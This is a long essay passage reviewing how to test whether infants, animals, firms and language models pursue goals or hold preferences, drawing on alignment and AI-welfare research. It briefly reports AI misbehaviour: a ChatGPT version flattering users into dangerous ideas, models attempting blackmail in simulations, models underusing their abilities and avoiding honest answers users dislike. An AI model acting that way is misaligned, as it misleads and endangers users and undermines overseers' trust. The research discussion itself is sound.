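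*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) sets a much higher standard. An agent must build a model of the world, use it to compare the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably take the best one. The larva and the seedling would presumably both fail.

A profile describes a plant better than a single verdict does. But the robot has to decide whether to water the plant for its own sake or only because the adult likes it, so someone would still have to say which profiles are enough to justify watering it for its own sake.

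### Firms and ant colonies

Chai and Railton point out that an organised group may consist of agents and also be an agent itself. A causal test can show how both could be true.

Suppose a firm that charges p pounds for its product sells 100 − p units, and each unit costs 20 pounds to make. Its profit is

(p − 20)(100 − p),

which is highest at a price of 60. But a sales manager sets the price, and his bonus is a share of the revenue, p(100 − p), which is highest at 50. He charges 50.

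Now the cost of making each unit rises to 40 pounds. A price chosen for profit should rise to 70 pounds, while one chosen for revenue should stay at 50. If the price stays at 50, the test indicates that it serves the manager's bonus and not the firm's profit.

At that price, however, the firm makes only 500 pounds when it could make 900. After some months the owners notice and start paying the manager a share of the profit instead, and he raises the price to 70. An experimenter who waited that long would find that the price does respond to profit. The manager and the firm are both agents, but the manager adapts within days and the firm within months. An observer needs to include the bonus in the model to find the manager, and to keep watching for months to find the firm.

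When an ant colony can reach food by a short bridge or a long one, most of the ants usually end up on the short one, even though no ant is trying to find the shortest route or needs to compare the bridges. Ants that happen to take the short bridge return sooner, so scent builds up on it faster, and other ants follow the stronger scent. The compression test gives a borderline result here because "the colony takes the shortest route" and "each ant follows the strongest scent" are about equally short descriptions.

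The answer is clearer when experimenters open the short bridge only after a trail has formed on the long one. Colonies of some species then stay on the long bridge. Their earlier route was efficient because both bridges were open from the start. A colony that did switch would have a stronger claim to be an agent, even if no single ant noticed the difference.

Groups also compete, which makes their goals harder to infer. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice racing for the same cheese. If one walks away, it may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be trying to mislead the other. Each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and Rajcic and Søgaard argue that accounting for this makes goal-directedness computationally intractable to measure. A firm that sells at a loss to drive out a rival poses a similar problem. An observer may still be able to infer the firm's goal, since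 it will probably raise its price once the rival has gone. But an observer who left the rival out of the model would conclude that the firm had stopped caring about profit.

### How fully language models use their abilities

When a language model works on a task, a compression test that ignores computing time strongly favours explaining its behaviour by a goal, as it does with AlphaGo, because the request may be a single sentence while the mechanism consists of billions of numbers.

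Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal it has been given. Their score is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two simulated blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and each measurement had a typical error of 10%, but there was no limit on the number of measurements. The researchers first tested how accurately each model could estimate a block's height when that was its only task. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured equally well during the larger task.

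Suppose there are five blocks. Two chosen at random make a tower 15 centimetres tall on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5 centimetres. If a model measures well enough to average 17.2 centimetres but its towers average 16.5, its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17.2 − 15), or about 0.68.

Most of the eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic scored below 1 on some tasks. They all measured less when measuring was only a step towards something else. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor tower without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about them. The researchers ran the tests in March and April 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the method still applies.

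Its advantage is that it separates effort from skill. An infant who did its best with weak arms would score 1 even if it rarely reached the toy. But calculating the score requires finding out what the infant can do when it tries, which already assumes that it tries.

The score isn't a test of agency either. A thermostat that heats exactly when the room is cold does everything its abilities allow, so it would score 1, higher than most of the models. A low score doesn't show that a model lacks goals, because the score covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or to finish quickly, so a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing another goal.

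### Goals and beliefs inside language models

A model may also do badly because it misunderstands its situation. Arghal and colleagues used the internal activations of GPT-OSS-20B to reconstruct a rough map of the maze it was navigating. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been correct on the reconstructed map. They take this to mean that many of the model's failures come from a poor picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

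This is plausible, but the percentage makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In a maze with few walls, two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so many mistakes will look correct on an inaccurate map by chance. The real maze also predicted the model's moves slightly better overall than the reconstructed one. In preliminary experiments, changing the activations at a single layer had no effect on the moves, so it isn't clear that the model was using the map the researchers found.

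Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) have better causal evidence in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They gave multi-step programming tasks to Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, a model trained to write code. They found 122 attention heads (components that carry information from one part of the text to another) whose combined output indicates the next step before the model starts to write it. When they copied this output from a task in one programming language into a task in another, the model carried out the copied step in the new language about 87% of the time on average. One would expect this of a goal, which can stay the same when the means of reaching it change.

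But Sen Sharma and colleagues also report that models of this size don't robustly keep to a goal when they meet an unexpected obstacle, and doing so is close to what a causal test requires. On their account, the model works out what remains to be done by repeatedly rereading the request and comparing it with what it has written so far, rather than carrying its goal along as it writes. The researchers could redirect the model halfway through a step by changing what the 122 heads read from the request.

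The goal seems to be stored mainly in the user's request. If the robot tried to satisfy both the user and a chatbot working on her instructions, it would probably count her wish twice.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports a compression test for beliefs. Researchers asked models many questions about the same case, such as a patient who might have kidney disease, and checked whether a single number could predict all the answers. If it can, the model behaves as though it had one belief about the patient. The probabilities that models stated measured such beliefs fairly well, especially for the most capable models. These results aren't evidence about what the models want, since a weather forecast can also give consistent probabilities.

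*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that there is no strong evidence that language models have the forms of agency people sometimes attribute to them. That is reasonable about agency in a demanding sense. In the weaker sense that the formal tests use, there is good evidence that language models pursue goals while they work on a task.

### How many people think chatbots have minds

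*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) presents the first nationally representative survey on sentient AI. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, reports that about 20% of the US adults surveyed thought sentient AI already existed. Comșa also describes a study in which most American participants allowed at least some possibility that language models are conscious, and another in which most participants attributed at least some consciousness to GPT-3, a voice chatbot and a robot vacuum cleaner. The vacuum cleaner result suggests that "at least some" is a very low threshold. People still attribute much less sentience to AI systems than to living things.

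The 20% figure rests on data from 2023 or earlier, and newer results don't directly update it. *Americans Don't Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (Gault, 2026) reports on the 2026 round of the same survey. Almost 70% agreed that most people who are important to them think AIs cannot have feelings. This question was about other people's opinions, so the remaining 30% may not themselves believe that AIs can have feelings. Over five years, the share who thought AIs deserve respect fell from about 75% to 63%, and the share who expected sentient machines to harm people rose from 69% to 82%. If people answer questions about machine minds based on their feelings about the industry, their answers are poor evidence about the machines.

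How researchers recruit participants also affects the results. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared a nationally representative sample with volunteers from Prolific, a popular recruitment website, and found substantial differences in their attitudes to AI.

It is also unclear what people mean when they call a chatbot conscious. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) says that nobody has systematically investigated which mental states such statements express. Someone who says "it understands me" might be stating a considered belief, describing how the conversation feels, or speaking loosely. The paper also says that experts widely regard current chatbots as not conscious, or the evidence as inconclusive.

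The survey results don't contradict the formal tests, because the surveys were about feelings and consciousness, while the tests are about goals. A person could think, without contradiction, that a chatbot pursues the goal in its prompt but feels nothing.

### The argument that agency depends on a frame

Whether a language model has a goal of its own depends partly on whether the request counts as part of the system. Abel and colleagues argue that every judgement of agency depends on choices like this one. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that an observer has to make an independent choice before judging any of these four conditions.

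The first step is to decide where the system's boundary lies. In Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, the stick works much like a finger if she is feeling her way through a dark room with it, but it is just another object if she is only carrying it. Abel and colleagues give a similar example from machine learning, where one can draw the boundary around a whole neural network and its random-number generator, or around only the network's last few layers. The best policy may differ between the two.

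The second premise is about where an action comes from. A bird flapping its wings is the source of its own movement, but a wall that collapses when a wrecking ball hits it is not. Working this out from a causal model requires choosing the variables first, and that choice can determine whether the model contains an agent. Kenton and colleagues say this about their own discovery procedure.

The premise about goals is based on the fact that any behaviour maximises something. Even a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock, and an observer needs a further principle to dismiss such goals.

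The last premise is about adaptation. Abel and colleagues quote Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A thermostat changes its output whenever the temperature crosses 20 degrees, but its rule stays the same, so whether it adapts depends on which changes an observer decides to count.

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is relative to a frame made up of these four choices, and that the choices are arbitrary.

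### Does this make the verdicts arbitrary?

The premises establish that a verdict on whether something is an agent is incomplete without the frame used to reach it. For example, "The thermostat is not an agent" could be true of the switch on the wall but false of the switch and the company that designs it, considered as one system.

The premises about causal variables and adaptation are only that two frames disagree in some cases, which doesn't establish that changing the frame always changes the verdict. For example, Bohr's person is an agent whether or not the stick counts as part of her. Moving the boundary changes what she can reach and feel, but nobody would conclude that she has no preferences.

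Speed also depends on a frame. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and neither figure is arbitrary once the frame is known. The comparison makes agency look slightly better understood than it is, because physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and nobody has such rules for agency. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet defined frames mathematically or proved their claim formally.

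An observer can't assign just any meaning to a system's internal states. Biehl and Virgo point out in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* that if internal states stand for beliefs, those beliefs must change as Bayes' rule requires whenever new information arrives. Suppose a thermostat has only two internal states, one for a cold reading and one for a warm reading. An observer proposes that the "cold" state is a 90% belief that the room is cold, that the thermostat takes its sensor to be right nine times out of ten, and that it assumes the temperature hasn't changed since the last reading. After a second cold reading, the belief should rise to about 99%, but the thermostat is still in the same state, which the observer has defined as 90%. The interpretation therefore contradicts itself, whoever proposes it. The observer could still attribute cruder beliefs to the thermostat.

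People are free to choose a definition of agency, but the one they choose can also have consequences they didn't choose. Adlam and colleagues prove that no purely quantum system can meet their three conditions for agency. Building a model of the world requires copying information from the surroundings, and comparing several actions requires copying the model, but quantum mechanics rules out copying an unknown quantum state.

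### How to choose a frame

Abel and colleagues don't settle how to choose a frame, but they suggest following Dennett and choosing the one that best predicts or explains what happens. This works well for some of the choices. It favours daily readings for the seedling, because they show a regular turn towards the window that would be hard to see in readings taken every second. It favours brain activity as the output for the unresponsive patients, because that activity changes predictably in response to commands.

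Prediction is less helpful for deciding where a system's boundary lies. The manager's bonus predicts the firm's price this week and the firm's profit predicts it over the year, so neither boundary is better overall. A value learner could also replace part of the system and see whether the goal remains. Bohr's person carries on as before if somebody gives her a different stick, but if she hands her stick to someone else, it serves that person's purposes, so her goals lie in her and not in the stick. If the firm hires a new manager and the price soon returns to the most profitable level, the goal of profit lies in the firm or its owners.

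With a language model, this procedure suggests that the goal lies in the request, because changing the request changes the goal and changing the model usually doesn't. But the procedure would give the same result for an obedient employee, who also has wishes that aren't in her instructions. Replacing parts can therefore locate a particular goal without ruling out others.

Whatever principle a value learner uses, its designers should fix the frame before the learner has computed which verdict each frame would produce. Otherwise it could choose a boundary or a time step that classifies an infant as a device when the infant's preferences are inconvenient.

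### Where each test fails

Compression tests are weakest when a system's chosen outputs provide little information. They miss the motionless patient and can't distinguish a mouse with only two options from a simple rule. They also pass things that succeed by accident. Causal tests can rule out accidental success, but they miss systems that take longer to adapt than the experimenter waits, such as firms, and systems that don't notice or understand the experimenter's change. People overlook agents that are slow, still or unfamiliar, and they mistake darts that merely point at something for agents.

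The tests fail in different cases, so a disagreement between them can indicate what kind of system is being observed. If a system passes a compression test but fails a causal test that it had time to learn from, its success may be an accident, or the goal may belong to whatever designed it. If it passes only the causal test, the observer may have recorded too few kinds of behaviour. If people see an agent in a system that fails both formal tests, the observer should check for cues such as facing and direct approach. But a disagreement is informative only when the tests use the same frame. If one test concerns the manager this week and the other concerns the firm this year, they can disagree without either being wrong.

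The three tests agree about the unresponsive patient, but all three verdicts rest on the same absence of movement, so they count as one piece of evidence rather than three.

It also matters how each test usually errs. In the patients that Bodien and colleagues studied, functional MRI and EEG agreed hardly more often than chance. Suppose that each method detects 38% of the patients who can follow commands, and wrongly detects a response in 5% of those who can't. A positive result then multiplies the odds that a patient can follow commands by 7.6, while a negative result multiplies them by only 0.65. If the two methods err independently, one positive and one negative result together still raise the odds about fivefold. A value learner should likewise give much more weight to a pass than to a failure on any test that misses most real agents. It should do the opposite with a test that a thermostat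 passes as easily as a mouse does, because a pass on that test is weak evidence.

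## When a pursued goal counts as a preference

Suppose the household robot has run every test it can and concluded that the adult, the infant and the dog all pursue goals, and that the chatbot does too while it has a task. To help any of them, the robot has to infer what they prefer from what they pursue. It can't do this from behaviour alone, even if it knows everything they would ever do.

### One behaviour, three interpretations

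Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this by dividing an agent into a reward function and a planner. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and mistakes, and it turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy.

Suppose an adult decides each evening whether to open her bedroom window. She always opens it on warm evenings and never on cold ones. At least three combinations of planner and reward produce this behaviour.

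| Planner | Reward | How a robot would help on a warm evening |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for opening when it is warm or leaving shut when it is cold, otherwise 0 | Open the window |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for those same actions, otherwise 0 | Keep the window shut |
| Opens when it is warm and leaves shut when it is cold, whatever the reward | Always 0 | Do nothing |

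She could be a rational agent with one goal, an anti-rational agent with the opposite goal, or an agent with no goal. All three descriptions predict the same behaviour on every possible evening, so watching her for longer can't show which is correct. Other rewards also fit her behaviour, because a planner that ignores the reward acts the same way whatever the reward is.

The usual remedy of preferring the simplest explanation doesn't work here. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. All three pairs in the table can also be constructed from the policy with a short recipe. If describing everything the adult would ever do took a million bits and each conversion, in either direction, took 50, the three pairs would each be at most about 100 bits longer than the shortest pair.

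The pair that people would consider correct is probably longer, because it has to specify her mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes what people will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a correct planner would have to include such details. They argue for this part and don't prove it. They do prove that reversing both the planner and the reward adds very little length, so even the correct pair has a mirror image that is about as simple and recommends the opposite help. (All of this assumes a programming language in which operations like "take the highest" and "reverse the sign" are short. One could contrive a language in which the correct pair is the shortest.)

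This result doesn't undermine the compression tests. If the shortest program that reproduces the adult's behaviour works by planning, that is still evidence that she pursues something, even if one can label the whole program "planner" and set the reward to zero. But the robot needs a further assumption to work out what would count as helping her, such as the one recommended earlier, that creatures do better than chance by their own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative because observations can't establish it.

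### More evidence about the same person

In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong argues that people's behaviour reveals what they want only because we assume they are like other humans. Suppose Alice, a poker player, calls Bob's bet. She may want money and expect to win, or she may be in love with Bob and want to lose to him. Given that assumption, an observer could find out which by watching how she responds when he flirts, or what she does after glimpsing his cards. Without it, these observations wouldn't settle the question, because an agent could want Bob and yet behave like a money-lover in every situation. Such an agent would be a very strange person, but its behaviour would still be consistent with wanting Bob.

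A related objection is that people's values support one another. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) treats values as psychological facts and argues that an observer can infer some of a person's values from that person's other values. If Miriam gets vaccinated because she believes it prevents flu, she presumably wants to avoid flu. This is how we know a stranger wouldn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, although we have never seen the stranger near one.

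Such links greatly narrow the possibilities, but they don't determine whether an agent values or disvalues the outcomes it pursues. Suppose Miriam values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and thinks that vaccination lowers her risk from 30% to 10%. On de Font-Reaulx's formula, being vaccinated is worth −10 − (−30) = 20 to her. If she valued flu at +100, vaccination would be worth −20, but she would still get vaccinated if she were anti-rational and always chose the worse option. Reversing her basic values also reverses all the values that depend on them, so her values remain as consistent as before.

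### Preference as an interpretation people share

In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong concludes that a preference is a way of interpreting an agent, not a fact about it. People instinctively interpret each other in much the same way, so the interpretation feels like part of the world. Armstrong's preference stance is for finding out what to satisfy, unlike Dennett's intentional stance, which is for predicting behaviour. On this view, a superintelligent machine could predict people perfectly and conclude that they are fully rational without being mistaken.

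Human attribution would then be part of the criterion. Armstrong thinks this makes value learning feasible in practice, because people largely agree about who is angry and agree that alcohol impairs judgement. Designers could extract these shared assumptions from people and give them to the machine.

One commenter compared preferences to temperature. A scale can assign higher numbers to hotter things or to colder ones, and simplicity favours neither, but some things really are hotter than others. In the same way, the sign of a reward function may be a convention while the adult's liking for cool air is a fact about her. Armstrong replied that a generic outside observer would not attribute any specific set of preferences to us. The commenter seems to be right that liking can be real even if the formula is underdetermined. But a thermometer works because heat expands the liquid inside it, and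 the robot needs something comparable that differs between a pleased adult and a displeased one. It can't use her behaviour, because both descriptions of her predict the same behaviour.

The shared interpretation is also sometimes wrong. People see darts as hunting and slow walkers as mindless, and Armstrong gives the example of people who saw an angry Thor in a thunderstorm. People also don't always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and an experiment in which people disagreed about which choice was rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument.

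A defender can answer that people correct such mistakes, and that the criterion should be what they would say after learning about electricity. This is a better criterion, but it no longer uses instinct as the standard. Another commenter objected that extracting the assumptions from people's heads is no easier than extracting their preferences, since both require interpreting a brain. Armstrong agreed, but thinks both are possible.

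The shared assumptions are more useful for working out what a creature wants than for deciding whether it wants anything. Crying alone doesn't show whether an infant is unhappy or enjoying a good cry, but nearly everyone would agree that the infant is unhappy. They would say the same of a crying doll if they didn't know it was a doll, so the robot needs a condition beyond people's reactions to exclude the doll.

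### Four further conditions

Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several conditions that could separate preferences from other pursued goals. The verdicts below are inferences from those conditions, and several are uncertain.

| Condition | Insects | Infants | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal is the system's own | Yes, if inherited goals count | Yes, if inherited goals count | Not the task in the prompt, but possibly habits from training |
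| The system is sentient | Open question | Yes | Open question |
| The system has robust agency | At most a simple form | At most a simple form | Some of the abilities, often more than an infant |
| The system represents outcomes as better or worse | Unclear | Probably | Yes, but perhaps without being moved by it |

The choice of condition matters most for comparing infants with language models. An infant is more likely to count as having preferences if the value learner requires sentience, and a language model may be more likely to count if the value learner requires planning and reflection.

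### Goals of its own

*Validity Is What You Need* (2025) describes an "agent-for" as a system that acts for a purpose that is meaningful to somebody else. Excluding goals of this kind would stop a robot from counting one wish twice, such as once for a thermostat and again for its makers. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) instead distinguishes agents by their ability to develop new goals beyond those that every autonomous system is given at the start. For example, an animal that has learned from its peers to crack open one kind of object may begin trying to open every object it finds.

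The problem with this condition is that nobody's goals are entirely self-made. Infants get their hunger from evolution, and adults get many of their wishes from parents and advertisements. A better condition is that a system keeps its goal when the goal stops serving whatever produced it. People who use contraception still want sex even when it won't lead to children, so the desire is their own. But persistence isn't enough, because a thermostat connected to a cooler instead of a heater also keeps working as before. The system would have to keep the goal while changing how it pursues it.

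A chatbot's task usually fails this condition, because the goal disappears when the user withdraws the request. But training can give a system lasting goals that no one intended. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an agent trained on a reward function may not adopt that reward as its goal. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that AI agents already promote goals of their own. It mentions a version of ChatGPT that flattered users to the point of encouraging dangerous ideas, and models that attempted blackmail in simulations.

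Experts disagree about whose goal it is in such cases. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one respondent attributed the harm to human values imprinted into the model. Another thought that even a subtask a system sets itself while carrying out a user's request is the system's own goal. The flattery is an accident of training, because it arose from users rewarding it, but an accidental origin doesn't disqualify a goal. A child's craving for sugar is an accident of evolution in much the same way, and we still attribute the craving to the child.

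### Being able to feel

If nothing ever feels good or bad to a system, it is hard to see who is worse off when a robot ignores the system's goal. This is the main reason for requiring sentience, the capacity for pleasant or unpleasant experiences.

The best objection is that people can have preferences about things they will never experience. Suppose the adult wants her letters burned unread after her death, and the robot reads them. She never finds out, but most people would say the robot has acted against her wishes. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) describes the view behind this judgement, that satisfying a desire can benefit someone whether or not they feel it. Some philosophers extend the view to beings that have desires but no consciousness.

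Someone who thinks preferences require sentience can reply that the adult was able to feel when she formed the wish. Her case shows that a sentient being can have a preference about something it won't feel, but not that a system which has never felt anything can have one. This reply seems to answer the example of the letters, but it works less well against Shelly Kagan's example of a conscious being that wants to see blue although the experience isn't pleasant for it. That being wants something without any good or bad feelings, so consciousness might be enough for a preference.

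Sentience is also difficult to detect. For animals, researchers identify features that accompany felt pain in people but not unconscious reactions to injury, then look for similar features in other species. Few people doubt that infants are sentient, because they closely resemble adults. For insects, the method gives only a probability. It is even less reliable for language models, because they have learned from human writing how people describe feelings. Long and colleagues therefore recommend relying more on the models' internal structure.

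Even that helps only if the right computations are sufficient for consciousness, which Long and colleagues consider neither clearly correct nor clearly incorrect. Their example, which is not an estimate for any real model, supposes a 30% to 50% chance that computation is enough and a 30% to 50% chance that a particular system is conscious if it is. The chance that the system is conscious is then between 9% and 25%.

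### Planning and reflection

Long and colleagues also consider whether a system could matter morally because of how it pursues goals, even if it feels nothing. They call this capacity robust agency and describe three levels. An intentional agent acts on beliefs, desires and intentions. A reflective agent can also endorse or reject its own desires, as a smoker does when she wishes she didn't want a cigarette. A rational agent can adopt principles and assess whether its desires are justified.

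The levels give the robot a reason to treat some of the adult's goals differently from others. If she smokes but rejects the desire to smoke, helping her quit serves the wish she endorses.

Requiring reflection for having preferences, however, would exclude a six-month-old infant and almost certainly every insect. Long and colleagues avoid this result because they treat robust agency as possibly sufficient for moral importance, but not necessary. An infant can qualify by being sentient instead. Meeting the condition can therefore give a value learner a reason to include a system, but failing it is never a reason to exclude one.

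Language models have been gaining the relevant abilities. One example Long and colleagues gave in 2024 is Voyager, a program that used a language model to play Minecraft, setting its own goals, writing code to achieve them and keeping a library of the skills it had learned. They concluded that the technology to create key properties of robust agents already existed, but they did not claim that such systems were robust agents.

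Using the lowest level as a test is also circular. An intentional agent is one that acts on its desires, so a robot applying the test must already be able to recognise a desire. Long and colleagues say roughly that a desire represents how things ought to be, which leads to the last condition.

### Treating outcomes as better or worse

In reply to the commenters, Armstrong proposed looking for preferences inside the agent. People often build a mental model of a situation and label some of its outcomes as better or worse than others. Armstrong calls a model with such a label a proto-preference. Two systems can behave identically but contain different labels, so his proposal avoids the impossibility result, which concerns only behaviour. In the window example, the robot would check whether the adult's brain marks a stuffy room as bad.

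This condition comes closest to what the robot needs, but a system can label outcomes as good or bad without those labels reflecting its own preferences. When the adult imagines what the dog wants, her brain also contains labels for the dog's outcomes, and the robot mustn't mistake them for hers. A language model that has read millions of reviews must likewise represent what many different people consider good. A chess program also scores positions as better or worse, but few people think it minds losing.

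One can exclude the borrowed labels by requiring that a label guide the system's own choices. The adult's idea of a good dinner for the dog, for example, doesn't lead her to eat that dinner. This requirement doesn't exclude the chess program, so anyone who thinks the program has no preferences must add another condition, probably sentience. It also doesn't settle whether most insects have preferences. An insect that weighs food against danger on a common scale might qualify, while one with a separate fixed response to each would not, and their behavior could look the same. Neuroscientists can't yet find such labels reliably even in people, as one of Armstrong's critics stressed.

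### Do language models have stable preferences?

Language models are easier to examine than insects because researchers can ask them thousands of questions and read their internal states. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a utility to every outcome.

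Larger models were much more consistent. A model that chose at random would choose A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse, in a quarter of all triples of outcomes. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activations, which is some evidence that the models represent outcomes as better or worse. Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

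Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models in a meaningful sense, but they mostly measured the answers models gave when asked to choose. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models answered with their highest-ranked option a little over 60% of the time.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether such rankings motivate anything. They first reproduced the finding on seven models, where the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake compared the entries.

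| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to make an effort against not urged | 76.8% |
| Called "world-class" against called "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could clearly do better work, but the prospect of an outcome they had ranked highly didn't get them to do it. Disbelief in the sponsor doesn't seem to explain this, because the harmful outcomes were just as fictional and still made the work worse. Zhou and Ackerman had picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the models may have been responding to a trained aversion and not their own ranking.

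The newest work uses real tasks instead of hypothetical outcomes. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models a choice between two tasks and made them start on the one they chose. Given a short and a long version of the same task, models picked the short one more often for tedious work, such as sorting words, than for creative work of the same length, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't want to hear. The size of this effect implies that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven.

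The prompt contains no request for either habit, and developers have good reason to want models that do tedious work. These habits are therefore better candidates for a model's own preferences than the tasks that users give it. But Wang and colleagues had no access to versions of the models from before their training as assistants, so they couldn't determine where the habits came from. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

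Another of their findings, that nearly every model preferred "leisure" questions to questions from real people, is weaker than it sounds. The researchers wrote the leisure questions by working backwards from what models produce when allowed to write anything, so the result shows that models' choices match what they write freely. This consistency could just mean that models are most likely to write that kind of text.

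The choices also depend on things that shouldn't matter. Several models strongly favoured either the first option or the second. When Wang and colleagues excluded those models, the link between capability and consistency largely disappeared for choices between professional tasks but mostly held for the questions. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) likewise found that models were coherent about the economic content of a choice but still reacted to irrelevant features of how it was presented.

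Asking the models doesn't resolve the matter. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, had models estimate the probability that a patient was ill and then, separately, make a diagnosis. Ignoring the option to defer, a model that diagnoses illness whenever the probability exceeds 20% behaves as if missing an illness were four times as bad as a false alarm, because

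0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1.

The models' decisions were fairly consistent with a ratio of this kind. But all of the models had difficulty reporting the ratio that explained their decisions, or adopting a different one on request.

The evidence supports fairly stable dispositions to choose, especially in capable models, but it is much weaker for preferences about the world. The models act on their choices between tasks, which are choices about what to write next, but their rankings of lives and policies did not affect how well they worked. A value learner would have more reason to believe that a chatbot prefers metaphor tasks to sorting tasks than that it wants a particular policy.

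### Whether preferences capture what people value

People might not meet this standard either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are a poor model even of human values. People often construct a preference when they need one, from reasons and values that a ranking leaves out. Suppose the adult won't read her sister's diary because it would be a betrayal. Then the sister goes missing, and the diary might show where she is. A robot that has recorded only that the adult prefers to leave the diary unread has no way to tell what to do now. Her reason would at least let it recognize why this case is different.

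Some values may also have no common scale. Imagine that the adult can't decide between a job abroad and staying near her mother, and that an extra 100 pounds a year for the job doesn't settle it. If she had been exactly indifferent, the extra money would have made her choose the job. So neither option is better for her, and they aren't equally good either. No utility function can represent this, because given any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.

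One reply is that a richer model can solve these problems without giving up preferences. De Font-Reaulx also complains that a utility function can't express that someone values one thing because of another, and proposes networks that record such connections. These would work for the diary but not for the job, since each outcome still gets a single number. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention models that allow gaps in a ranking, which seem better suited to the adult's situation.

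Her indecision also matters for deciding which systems have preferences. A large language model that answers every question, with hardly any cycles in its choices, looks more like a textbook rational agent than she does. A value learner that took coherence as the sign of a genuine preference would be more confident in the model's choice between a parrot and a kayak than in her feelings about her mother.

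Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate and agree on these standards. This would help the infant, because a good carer feeds a hungry baby without first working out its utility function. But an infant can't negotiate, so somebody has to decide who counts as affected and who speaks for them. The robot also needs to know whom to care for, and it can't use standards of good care to determine whether the thing crying in the next room is a baby or a doll.

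## Choosing whose preferences to learn when the tests are uncertain

After the household robot runs its tests, it has only probabilities. It might be 95% sure that the dog has preferences, 10% sure that the chatbot does, and unable to tell whether the crying in the next room comes from a baby or a doll. It still has to decide whose preferences to act on. It could weight each system's preferences by the probability that the system has them. It could select systems by the part they played in the robot's origin. Or people could specify which systems count before they switch the robot on.

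### Counting everything in proportion

Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, works out the most inclusive rule for a cellular automaton, a world of cells like the Game of Life. Nothing in such a world is labelled as an agent, so Oesterheld treats the contents of every finite set of cells as a candidate and calls each one a structure.

A utility function u here scores whole histories of the world. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a structure s, existing at time i, has u as its goal:

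P(u | s, i) = P(s, i | u) · P(u) / P(s, i).

P(u) is a prior that favours functions with short descriptions. P(s, i | u) is the probability that a roughly rational being who wanted to maximise u would have chosen to put s there at that time. Oesterheld brings in this imaginary chooser because a physical world contains only the structure, without any separate "true intention" to discover. The value of a history h is then a sum over all times, all structures and all utility functions:

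V(h) = Σ_i Σ_s Σ_u P(u | s, i) · u(h).

A value learner that used this formula would not have to decide whether a stone is an agent. The sum includes the stone, but the stone is supposed to make no difference, because Oesterheld expects a meaningless structure to get a high probability only for constant functions, which give every history the same score.

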